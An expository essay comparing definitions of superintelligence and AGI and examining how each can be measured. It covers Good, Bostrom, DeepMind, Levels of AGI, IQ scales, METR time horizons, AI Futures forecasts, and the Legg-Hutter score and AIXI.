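# Defining intelligence above the human range, and comparing a superintelligence with groups of human experts

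## What "more intelligent than any human" has been taken to mean

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), a superintelligence is a system that far exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. The idea is older than the word. In a Gresham College lecture, Wilks (2019) traced it back at least to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that a machine might think "more intelligently than we do", and to the mathematician I. J. Good, whose definition appeared in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Philosophers, AI companies and campaigners have since written their own definitions, which do not all mean the same thing.

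The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) is just as unsettled. It means a system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks, but definitions differ on which person. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses the median human. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the campaign essay *Keep the Future Human*, sets a much higher standard for "full" AGI, requiring top expert level on essentially every cognitive task at once, which no living person could meet.

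### Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

Most of these definitions rest on a practical notion of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many different settings. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both among the DeepMind authors, gave it a mathematical form in 2007. Their Legg-Hutter score is an agent's average success over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. Nobody can run that test in full, but Genewein and colleagues use it more loosely, to support the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum, with AGI some way along it and artificial superintelligence (ASI) much further.

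Knowledge is different from intelligence. An encyclopedia holds more facts than any of its readers but pursues no goals. Good estimated that a person could learn at most ten million statements in a lifetime, and that a machine of the early 1960s could already store as many. He found human recall nearly magical. He expected people to mistake knowledge for intelligence in chess too, where a program might beat a grandmaster with only a stored opening trap. He called that a "hollow victory" and suggested shuffling the back-rank pieces before each game to make memorised openings useless.

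A single skill does not amount to intelligence in this sense either. A pocket calculator is better at long division than anyone alive, but it can do little else. Consciousness is a separate matter, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious.

Judging intelligence by results alone is a choice that some researchers dispute. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) surveyed definitions of AGI and found that the definitions differ on whether a machine must also work in a human-like way. They argue that intelligence, like health, is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, so nobody can define it without taking a view on which behaviour is valuable. Their argument is about AGI, but it also applies to more intelligent systems.

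### From Good's machine to the current usage

Good described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His main argument depends on the word "all", because designing machines is one of those activities. Such a machine would design better machines than people can, those would design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. A machine that surpassed people at everything except designing machines would not start this process.

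Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his inference has a gap. His definition compares the machine with one man at a time, whereas teams design computers, and a machine could outdo each member of a team without outdoing the team as a whole. Many copies of the machine working together may well outdo the team, but that further assumes that people could afford to build them and that the copies would cooperate well.

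Three decades later, Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". "Practically every" allows a few gaps that Good's "all" did not. But the fields Bostrom named include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a system that excelled only at technical problems would not qualify. The intellect could be made of anything, such as a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, but he excluded companies and the scientific community.

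Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains the definition that people now quote most, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". It replaces the earlier "smarter" with "cognitive performance", which directs attention to what a system gets done. It also replaces the "best human brains" with "humans", which, read literally, could mean average ones. Bostrom probably did not intend to set a lower standard, since another wording in the book refers to "the best current human minds". The book also allows the advantage to come from speed, from many minds working together or from a better quality of thought.

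Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar, requiring an ASI to outperform large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They set it this high partly because a single AI system may run as millions of copies at once, which makes it hard to say whether it is an individual or a group. With a high enough bar, they don't have to decide. *What are AGI and superintelligence?* likewise requires a superintelligence to outperform "collective human expertise".

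Small differences in wording can change how a machine is classified. Suppose a system exactly matched the best living expert in every field. It would count as full AGI under the campaign chapter's definition. Genewein and colleagues would call it a form of superintelligence between their AGI and their ASI. It would not meet Good's definition or Bostrom's 1998 definition, because in each field some person would be its equal.

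### Four choices in every definition

Anyone who calls a machine more intelligent than people has to decide, knowingly or not, which tasks count, how to measure performance on them, which person or people to compare the machine with (the comparison group), and how large its lead must be. Specifying the comparison group means stating who is in it and what time, tools and knowledge they have, which few definitions do.

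| Definition | Tasks | Measure | Comparison group | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | All intellectual activities | Not stated | Any one person, however clever | "Far" |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Practically every field | How "smart" the intellect is | The best human brains | "Much" |
| Bostrom's 2014 book | Virtually all domains of interest | Cognitive performance | Humans | "Greatly" |
| Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | Performance, with the Legg-Hutter score as a loose guide | Large, well-coordinated groups of experts | Reliably better, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less |

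The choice of tasks is partly a matter of values. OpenAI's charter, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". They point out that this assumes other kinds of work matter less. Authors also disagree about physical tasks. Some leave them out, while the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test that requires a machine to go into an average American home and make coffee. If only cognitive tasks count, a system could qualify as a superintelligence and still fail Wozniak's test.

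Measures vary even more. In another proposal from that survey, Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar would test whether a machine can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. According to leaked documents mentioned in *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft equated AGI with AI that brings in $100 billion for OpenAI. Money is easy to count, but it can be a poor guide to intelligence, since a mediocre product with a good distributor can earn a great deal and the proof of a deep theorem may earn nothing.

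Early definitions compared a machine with one clever person, while later ones compare it with whole groups of experts. The vaguest definition is the most quoted. The range of human ability on a task, from the weakest living performer to the best, is often very wide, so a machine that beats "humans" could fall almost anywhere in that range. The campaign chapter concludes that there is no such thing as a "human level".

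Most definitions describe the margin by which a superintelligence must exceed humans with only an adverb, such as "far", "much" or "greatly". These words have no units, and nobody has a scale for general wisdom on which to measure the margin. Good came closest to a figure, half in play. He took an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and proposed to value an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, while admitting that the value might be negative. This is an estimate of the machine's monetary value, and is little guide to its intelligence. Genewein and colleagues use a coarse threshold, requiring only a significant gap between AGI and ASI. That is reasonable in a survey of technical possibilities, but a statute or a contract needs a more precise threshold.

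### A chess engine, a protein predictor and a frontier model

Chess engines easily pass three of the four tests but fail the one on tasks, because they only play chess. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that in November 2020 the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest grandmasters, after giving him a two-pawn advantage. The measure is clear (who wins), the opponent was close to the top of the human range, and the margin can be counted in pawns.

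Its superiority is uneven even in chess. The essay shows a blocked position in which White has extra pieces that cannot accomplish anything. A human player sees an obvious draw, but Stockfish, another leading engine, rates White as clearly winning until someone plays the moves out. "Superhuman at chess" therefore means superhuman at winning games. Judging any given position is a slightly different task, and people can still find positions that the engine misjudges.

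AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, is an odder case because its lead over humans depends on the comparison group. No biologist can do the job by thought alone, so its lead over an unaided person has no limit. But it cannot outscore a laboratory on accuracy, because scientists score its predictions against laboratory measurements. Its advantages there are mainly speed and cost. Genewein and colleagues rule out both AlphaFold and the Go-playing program AlphaGo as ASIs because each covers a single domain.

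Today's frontier models, the strongest general-purpose AI systems, come much closer on breadth. Genewein and colleagues list some of these models' achievements, which took a lot of computing power. One is a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. Models have also found nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system that would let users gain powers they should not have, and have drafted patches for them. They have translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The Navier–Stokes proof invites comparison with a whole research field rather than a single genius, since anyone in the field had been free to attempt it.

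Yet the same authors judge current models "not yet general enough" to count as AGI, even though their definition only requires matching the median person on most cognitive tasks. Models can be far above humans on some tasks and still miss this standard because they are below humans on others, a pattern called a jagged profile. Proving a result about fluids is not evidence that a model has the general wisdom or social skills that Bostrom listed in 1998, and a high average can hide a low score on either.

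A machine with a jagged profile therefore does not reach "human level" at a single point. By the time its weaker abilities reach the median, its stronger ones may be well beyond any expert, which is why Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things. The weak points also change over time, so a list of what machines cannot yet do would make a poor definition. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, whose examples date from the time of OpenAI's o3 model, placed the weak points in abstract reasoning and creative problem-solving, but AI's mathematical results in 2026 have made that out of date. A superintelligence might well be jagged too, provided that even its weaker abilities met the standard on nearly all tasks.

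### The official American usage

Since 29 September 2026 the word has had a much looser official sense in the United States. President Trump's Executive Order 14434 directs federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their own non-statutory documents. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, had noted a few days earlier that the administration was taking over an existing term of art. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, explains that the order changes the terminology but not the scope of federal law. The order uses an existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A spam filter meets this definition, which contains no comparison with humans and so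 specifies neither a comparison group nor a margin.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new statutory definition. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found "AI" and "Super Intelligence" side by side on departmental websites in early December. California's governor has told state agencies to keep using "AI". Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve "Super Intelligence" for frontier models that are near, or have reached, what he called "the high bar of super intelligence".

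A forecast that superintelligence will arrive by some year, a company's promise to stop short of it, or legislation about it has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, the measure, the comparison group and the margin. In the week of Giella's report, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Such a ban would cover spam filters under the executive order's definition, but would not cover any chess engine or protein predictor under DeepMind's.

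## Scales built from human performance, and where they run out

Researchers who want something more exact than "far" or "much" often start with rank. They give the same tasks to a machine and a sample of people, then report what share of the people the machine beat. This needs no theory of intelligence, and the result is easy to understand. The method works well across most of the human range, but it can't measure how far a superintelligence would exceed the best person, because there is nobody above that person to count.

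### Percentiles and levels

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed a scale of this kind called Levels of AGI. A "Competent" system (Level 2) does at least as well as the median skilled adult. "Expert" systems reach the 90th percentile and "Exceptional" ones the 99th. At the top level, a "Superhuman" system "outperforms 100% of humans". A narrow AI can earn a level on a single task, but a general AI has to perform at that level on most cognitive tasks. They call a general AI at the top level artificial superintelligence. They decline to give the exact share of tasks it would have to pass, but say it would be very high and probably below 100%.

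The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate people. METR's *AGI*, a briefing by a nonprofit that tests AI models, accordingly restates the top level as beating 100% of "skilled humans". The two wordings mean nearly the same thing, because people without a skill rarely beat everyone who has it.

The 100% threshold is harder to verify, because nobody can test all humans and beating everyone in a sample doesn't prove that a machine would beat everyone else. Suppose a machine reads scans better than each of 1,000 radiologists drawn at random. At the 95% confidence level, that result is still compatible with 3 in every 1,000 radiologists being better than the machine, or 300 people in a profession of 100,000. Chess avoids this problem because everyone knows who the best players are, but radiology has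 no world champion to test the machine against.

The top level also has no upper end. Morris and colleagues put the chess engine Stockfish there, and any successor, however much stronger, would stay at that level. They expect a superintelligence to have some skills that people lack altogether, such as communicating with animals. On such a task, a machine that understood one whale call in fifty might already outperform 100% of humans.

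*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, proposes describing a system by a profile across ten cognitive faculties instead of a single level. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these. An evaluator would test a system on a range of unpublished tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks under the same conditions to a large sample of people, and work out what percentage of the sample the system beats. The ten resulting percentiles would show uneven abilities that an average could hide. The paper profiles only hypothetical systems, and it reports large gaps in the tests for attention, learning,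 metacognition and social cognition.

Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whereas Morris and colleagues want people with the relevant skill. The choice of sample can greatly change a machine's rank. Suppose one adult in 500 can do research mathematics. A machine as good at mathematics as a strong undergraduate might then rank at the 99th percentile of the representative sample but below every mathematician.

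The highest profile that Burnell and colleagues describe is the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. If the faculties were statistically independent, only one person in 10^20 would reach it, and few would even though real abilities tend to go together. On any single faculty the standard is modest, because one person in a hundred does at least as well. Burnell and colleagues caution that no practical sample is likely to capture the full scope of human capabilities, and they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions from such a profile.

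In a footnote they consider a somewhat stronger test, scoring at or above the best person in the sample on every faculty. They add that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. Yet their chart of the 99th-percentile profile shows a system above the sample maximum, as if the two standards were interchangeable.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% means matching a well-educated adult. The scale therefore stops well short of the top of the human range. It gives up to ten points for each of ten abilities drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which has shaped the design of most major intelligence tests. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

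Each ability has a cap, so strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another. Both models got zero for storing new long-term memories. The caps also mean that the score cannot measure ability above the human level it describes. GPT-5 had all ten points for mathematics in 2025, so a model that proves new theorems would get the same ten. Hendrycks and colleagues intended this limit, as they set out to describe one educated person and explicitly exclude a "superhuman aggregate" of everyone's knowledge and skills.

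### What an IQ of 6,455 would mean

In his 2014 book, Bostrom imagined learning that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455. "We would have no idea of what such an AI could actually do," he wrote. It might only have special-purpose tricks for answering intelligence test questions. The number is also a problem because of how psychologists define IQ.

A modern IQ is a rank in disguise. The test's publisher gives it to a sample of people, puts their raw scores in order, and converts each rank into a point on a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If p is the share of people who score lower, then

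IQ = 100 + 15 × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the function that turns a share into a number of standard deviations from the mean. Someone who beats 84% of people is one standard deviation up and gets 115. The scores follow a normal curve because the publisher makes them do so, which means that the curve is no evidence of how ability itself is distributed.

The table applies the formula to a world of 8 billion people, as if all of them had taken the test.

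| Position | Standard deviations above the mean | IQ | People at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 1.3 | 119 | 800 million |
| 99th percentile | 2.3 | 135 | 80 million |
| Expected best of a random sample of 1,000 | 3.2 | 149 | About 5 million |
| Best of 8 billion | 6.3 | 195 | 1 |
| Bostrom's hypothetical AI | 424 | 6,455 | None |

The highest rank anyone can hold in the world's population is one in 8 billion. Under the normal curve, an IQ of 200 is already rarer than that, and the odds of an IQ of 6,455 are one in a number with about 39,000 digits. Nobody could ever observe a share that small, so the score would have to come from some other procedure and would no longer be an IQ in the ordinary sense. A measure that makes no reference to people, such as the Legg-Hutter score, does not have this limit.

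The 99th percentile is also a much lower standard than the best of a sample. About 80 million people reach the first, and about 5 million would reach the second if the sample had 1,000 people. The best of a sample is also unstable, so Burnell and colleagues had good reason to be wary of it. Nine times in ten, the top scorer among 1,000 random people will have an IQ between about 141 and 158, so two laboratories that ran the same study could set quite different standards. A laboratory with a larger sample would tend to set a higher standard for the same machine.

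### Twice the gap between the median and the best

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to quantify how far a superintelligence must exceed people. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines a superintelligence as an AI that leads the best humans by twice as much as the best humans lead the median professional, on virtually every cognitive task. This is more precise than an adverb such as "greatly", and it uses a familiar distance, since most professionals have some idea of how much better than them the best person in their field is.

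But this arithmetic only works on a scale where gaps are comparable. Suppose the median professional finishes a job in 100 minutes and the best human in 50. Measured in minutes, the gap is 50, so a superintelligence would have to beat the best human by 100 minutes, which is impossible because it would have to finish 50 minutes before it started. Measured in jobs per hour, the median is 0.6 and the best is 1.2, so a superintelligence would need 2.4, or 25 minutes a job. Measured in ratios, the best human is twice as fast as the median, and doubling that gap means being four times as fast as the best human, or 12.5 minutes a job. All three calculations apply the definition correctly. Ranks don't show which is right, because they record only the order of the finishers and not how far apart they are.

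A footnote gives a conversion, evidently to address this problem. It starts with a hypothetical unlimited sample from the process that produced the human population, for instance from "parallel Earths". It takes the percentile an AI would hold among all those people and converts it to standard deviations, as an IQ test does. On that scale, a superintelligence is three times as far above the median as the best human is. If the best human is one in 8 billion, the threshold is about 19 standard deviations, equivalent to an IQ of 385. Roughly one person in 10^80 would reach it, and 10^80 is a common estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

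Nobody can check a figure like that, and it may not exist, because human brains have limits of size, speed and energy. If the process that produces people cannot produce a mind above some level, then every AI above that level beats 100% of the imaginary people, and the formula places all of them at infinity. Both an AI slightly better than the best possible human and a vastly better one would then clear the threshold. If there is no such limit, the threshold describes someone who could in principle be born.

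The threshold also depends on how many people do the task. In a profession of 1,000 people, the best would typically be 3.2 standard deviations above the median, and the threshold would drop from 19 to just under 10. The AI Futures Project partly deals with this by redefining the median professional as the median of everyone who took the SATs, the American college admission tests, if they had all trained for the job. This makes the median more stable, but the level of the best professional may still depend on who actually went into the work.

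Another milestone in the same model, the "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI", only has to be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it is enough to know who does better, without measuring the gap. The group's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), focuses on that milestone and on AI that could replace the best human AI researchers. It defines the expert milestone slightly more strictly, as AIs "better than top human experts at virtually all tasks", and gives it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. People could in principle test that forecast by holding contests, but to test a forecast of the doubled gap they would first need to agree on a scale for each task.

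### Exams that people write and mark

An evaluator can also ignore rank and count correct answers. However, people still have to write the questions and the answer key, and every exam has a maximum score. When strong performers all score close to the maximum, the exam no longer distinguishes between them (a ceiling effect). If one system correctly answers 98% of questions of a certain kind and another answers 99.5%, the first makes four times as many mistakes. On an exam of 100 such questions, it would still score at least as high as the second about a quarter of the time.

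Mistakes in the answer key lower the ceiling further. If the key is wrong on 3 questions in 100, a system that answers everything correctly scores 97%, and one that makes exactly the same mistakes as the exam's writers scores 100%. Hard exams are likely to be affected most, because writers make more mistakes on difficult questions and fewer people can correct them. When a strong model disagrees with the key, the evaluators have to work out which is right, and they may eventually need a model's help.

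Researchers can extend a scale to measure higher ability by adding harder questions or by joining many overlapping benchmarks. But someone has to be able to write the harder questions and verify the answers.

### Timing people instead of grading them

METR's time horizon replaces the exam score with a quantity that has no built-in maximum. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined it as the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes with a success rate of 50%. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks and have the model attempt the same ones. They then fit a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time, and the model's horizon is the human time at which the curve falls to 50%. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

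The tasks became too easy for the strongest models in about a year. The version of the suite that METR (2026) described in March had about 230 tasks, and a model typically attempted each one eight times. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the suite had few tasks left that the model couldn't do, which was another form of the ceiling effect. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR had before its latest update.

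That update came in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones.

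Estimates are hard to avoid, because timing an expert on a three-month task takes three months and a lot of money. Cotra points out that even in the earlier suite, the long tasks more often had guessed human times. For some tasks, METR had no successful human attempt to time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to see how much this matters, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's original method averages only the successful human attempts, and accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28–47%. The trend is therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than any single horizon is of how a model compares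 with people.

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount, so hours do not supply the comparable unit that the doubled-gap definition lacked. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

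Horizons also vary between kinds of task. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because of poor perception. It put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, which is too short to pass Wozniak's test.

Longer tasks cannot extend the scale indefinitely. If a model outdid people at software tasks of every length, it would have an infinite horizon, because there would be no task length at which it began to fail. The AI Futures Project expects the trend to eventually shoot up to infinity for this reason. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, were unsure whether any finite horizon would correspond to the full automation of coding. Two models that outdid people at every length, one slightly and the other by a huge margin, would have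 the same infinite horizon, just as they would share the top level of Morris and colleagues' scale. The scale also cannot include tasks that no person can do, because they have no human completion time.

METR uses people as judges for some of its new tasks. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. People can judge work that is a little better than they could produce themselves, as a reader can recognise a better novel than he could write. How much better the work can be before their judgment fails is unclear, and probably varies from task to task.

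### Best performance and reliability

A 50% horizon is also a strange standard for comparison with professionals, since no employer would accept an accountant who got half the accounts wrong. METR's method can also produce an 80% horizon, but a system would still fail one in five tasks of that length. Success on hard tasks shows how good a system can be, but not how often it fails at easy ones.

One success at a task also does not show that a system can repeat it. Burnell and colleagues warn that a generative AI system can get very different results when it attempts the same task several times, particularly if the task is complex. Suppose two systems each answer 97% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try. The first makes errors at random, so it will get a given question right five times in a row only about 86% of the time. The second always fails the same 3% of questions and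 gets the rest right every time. A test with one try per question gives both systems the same score, but people could learn when to rely on the second and would have to keep checking the first.

Even a consistent system may fail at things that people find trivial. Poor perception could cause such failures, and METR gave it as one reason for the short computer-use horizons. A model could solve problems that no mathematician can solve and still misread a simple picture, and its mathematics score alone would not show this weakness.

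Easy tasks are also a problem for the phrase "outperforms 100% of humans". Plenty of adults can play noughts and crosses without ever losing, so even the most intelligent machine can only draw against them. Much of everyday cognition is like this, including reading a clock or noticing that a cup is empty. A definition that demands superiority on nearly all tasks has to leave such tasks out, count a tie as enough, or give credit for speed. A machine that usually reads a clock correctly but occasionally misreads it is still worse than a careful adult at telling the time.

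## Definitions that make no reference to humans

Percentiles, exams and time horizons all use people to set the scale, and they stop working somewhere above the best person. A definition written only in terms of programs and rewards might avoid that. The best-known attempt is the Legg-Hutter score. Legg and Hutter had distilled psychologists' definitions of intelligence into the ability to achieve goals in many settings, and *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) expresses each part of that idea mathematically.

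### The Legg-Hutter score

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever it interacts with. At each turn, the environment produces an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action that may affect later observations and rewards. The agent isn't told the goal, so it has to learn from the rewards it receives which actions lead to higher ones, much as a dog learns a trick from treats.

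In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent repeatedly guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, sees the result, and earns a reward if it was right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count of the results can do better.

V measures an agent's success in one environment as the total reward it can expect to collect there. Legg and Hutter include only environments where this total can never exceed 1. Suppose a correct guess in the coin game earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. An agent that always guesses one head has a V of 0.5 with fair coins, but 0.18 with coins that land heads 90% of the time.

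The next step is to combine the results from all environments. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, and measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment on some chosen computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a very short program can print it. A trillion random digits have a high K because no program much shorter than the digits themselves will do. An environment's weight is 2^(−K), so every extra bit halves it. The score of an agent π is

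Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ, meaning every one whose behaviour (including any element of chance) a program can describe.

The preference for simplicity is a version of Occam's razor. Nearly everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but 58 would count as wrong on an intelligence test. Like such a test, their weights favour agents that act on the simpler explanation.

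The score depends heavily on breadth. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would score very low, because chess is a single environment with a small weight and Deep Blue could do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude program would score higher just by recording which action has brought the most reward after each observation.

### AIXI, the highest possible score

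The formula does not refer to humans. The program that generates each environment also assigns the rewards, so nobody has to write an answer key, and an environment can be harder than anything people can solve. The scale has a maximum that does not depend on human ability.

The highest-scoring agent is a theoretical one called AIXI. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible, with a probability proportional to 2^(−K). After each observation, it raises the probability of environments in which that observation was likely and lowers the rest. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI maximises the same average that defines the Legg-Hutter score, so no agent can score higher. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment, since an agent built for a particular environment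 might beat it there. Even AIXI scores less than 1, because some environments give no reward whatever the agent does.

Nobody can compute the score or build AIXI. Confirming a value of K would require checking that no shorter program generates the same environment, but some of those programs run forever, and there is no general method for identifying them. AIXI uses these complexities to set its probabilities, so it is uncomputable too. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that ordinary programs can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing its early actions in a lookup table. This has little practical use because filling in the table would require AIXI.

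On this measure, a machine is above human if its Υ is higher than a person's. Nobody knows what a person would score. Legg and Hutter suspected that the score might not be very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for signals from human senses and the environments provide only symbols. Making the comparison would require choosing a reference machine and a particular person, and knowing the complexity of each environment and the expected reward in it for both that person and the machine being tested.

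Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, approximated the measure by generating random programs on a simple reference machine and testing agents in the environments those programs described. In principle, people could take such a test.

### Three agents in three environments

The score also depends on the choice of reference machine. Suppose, for example, that there are only three environments, whose shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Specialist A scores 1 in the first environment and 0 in the others. Specialist B scores 1 in the second and third. Machine M scores 0.7 in all three.

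| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Score | Score with weights reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| M | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6125 | 0.6125 |

M comes first even though, in each environment, one of the specialists beats it. Whether A and B could beat M as a team depends on how well they can tell which of them should act. If the weights are reversed to 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, B overtakes both A and M. M's lead is fairly robust, because it holds whenever the first environment has between 30% and 70% of the total weight. That share is 57% with the original weights and 14% with the reversed ones.

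Reversing the weights amounts to changing the reference machine. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so chess is a very simple environment in a language with a built-in command for it. On a different but also valid machine, the third environment could have the 1-bit program and the first the 3-bit one.

Any universal computer can imitate any other by running a translator program, so, by a standard theorem, switching computers changes K by at most the length of the translator. A few dozen bits hardly matter for many purposes, but the weights are powers of two, so a 10-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about 1,000, and a 100-bit translator by a factor of about 10^30.

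Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which its score is arbitrarily close to the maximum for that machine. Such a machine gives a very large weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent acts as the favoured one would, and gives zero reward for ever after any departure. Even AIXI can score terribly if it uses one machine and the score uses another, because nearly all the weight may fall on an environment in which AIXI's first move leads to zero reward for ever and every other first move leads to full reward. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard had likewise noted that a suitable reference machine can make a single environment decide any agent's score almost completely.

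One agent dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, so dominance can be judged without weights. An agent that earned 0.8 in all three toy environments would beat M with any weights. But Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates another over all computable environments. If two agents behave differently, there is a point at which they first choose different actions. Some computable environment leads both agents to that point, then gives full reward forever to an agent that acts as the first one did, and nothing to any other. A thermostat therefore beats a superintelligence in some environment. Ignoring that environment because nobody would care about it means giving it zero weight, which is still a choice of weights.

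The usual defence is that these reference machines are contrived and that a simple one would give sensible results. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness said their machine was the first and only one they had tried, and they found much the same results after making minor changes to it. This is mildly encouraging, but variants of one machine are a narrow test.

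Deciding which machines are simple or natural is also hard without already having a standard. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, which failed because the calculation does not converge. Another idea is to accept only machines with a short translator to and from some standard machine, but the choice of standard is open to the same objection. This rule would also exclude little. Leike and Hutter estimate that a machine rigged to a tolerance of one in a thousand needs only about 10 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. A translator in the other direction has to describe the ordinary machine and the favoured agent, and an agent that does nothing has a short description.

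### Tasks that matter to nobody, and thinking that costs nothing

Most computable environments interest no one, and the ones people care about may barely affect an agent's score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. The exact cut-off varies with the reference machine, but one always exists because the weights have a finite sum. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect chess would add less than one part in 10^301 to an agent's score.

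Legg and Hutter can reply that an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones, and that such an agent would be formidable at almost anything. This is a fair defence of using the score to rank agents, but the difference between two scores does not show how far apart the agents are in ability. Two machines might differ enormously in their ability to do science and have scores that agree to 300 decimal places. The score therefore cannot specify the margin that words like "greatly" leave vague.

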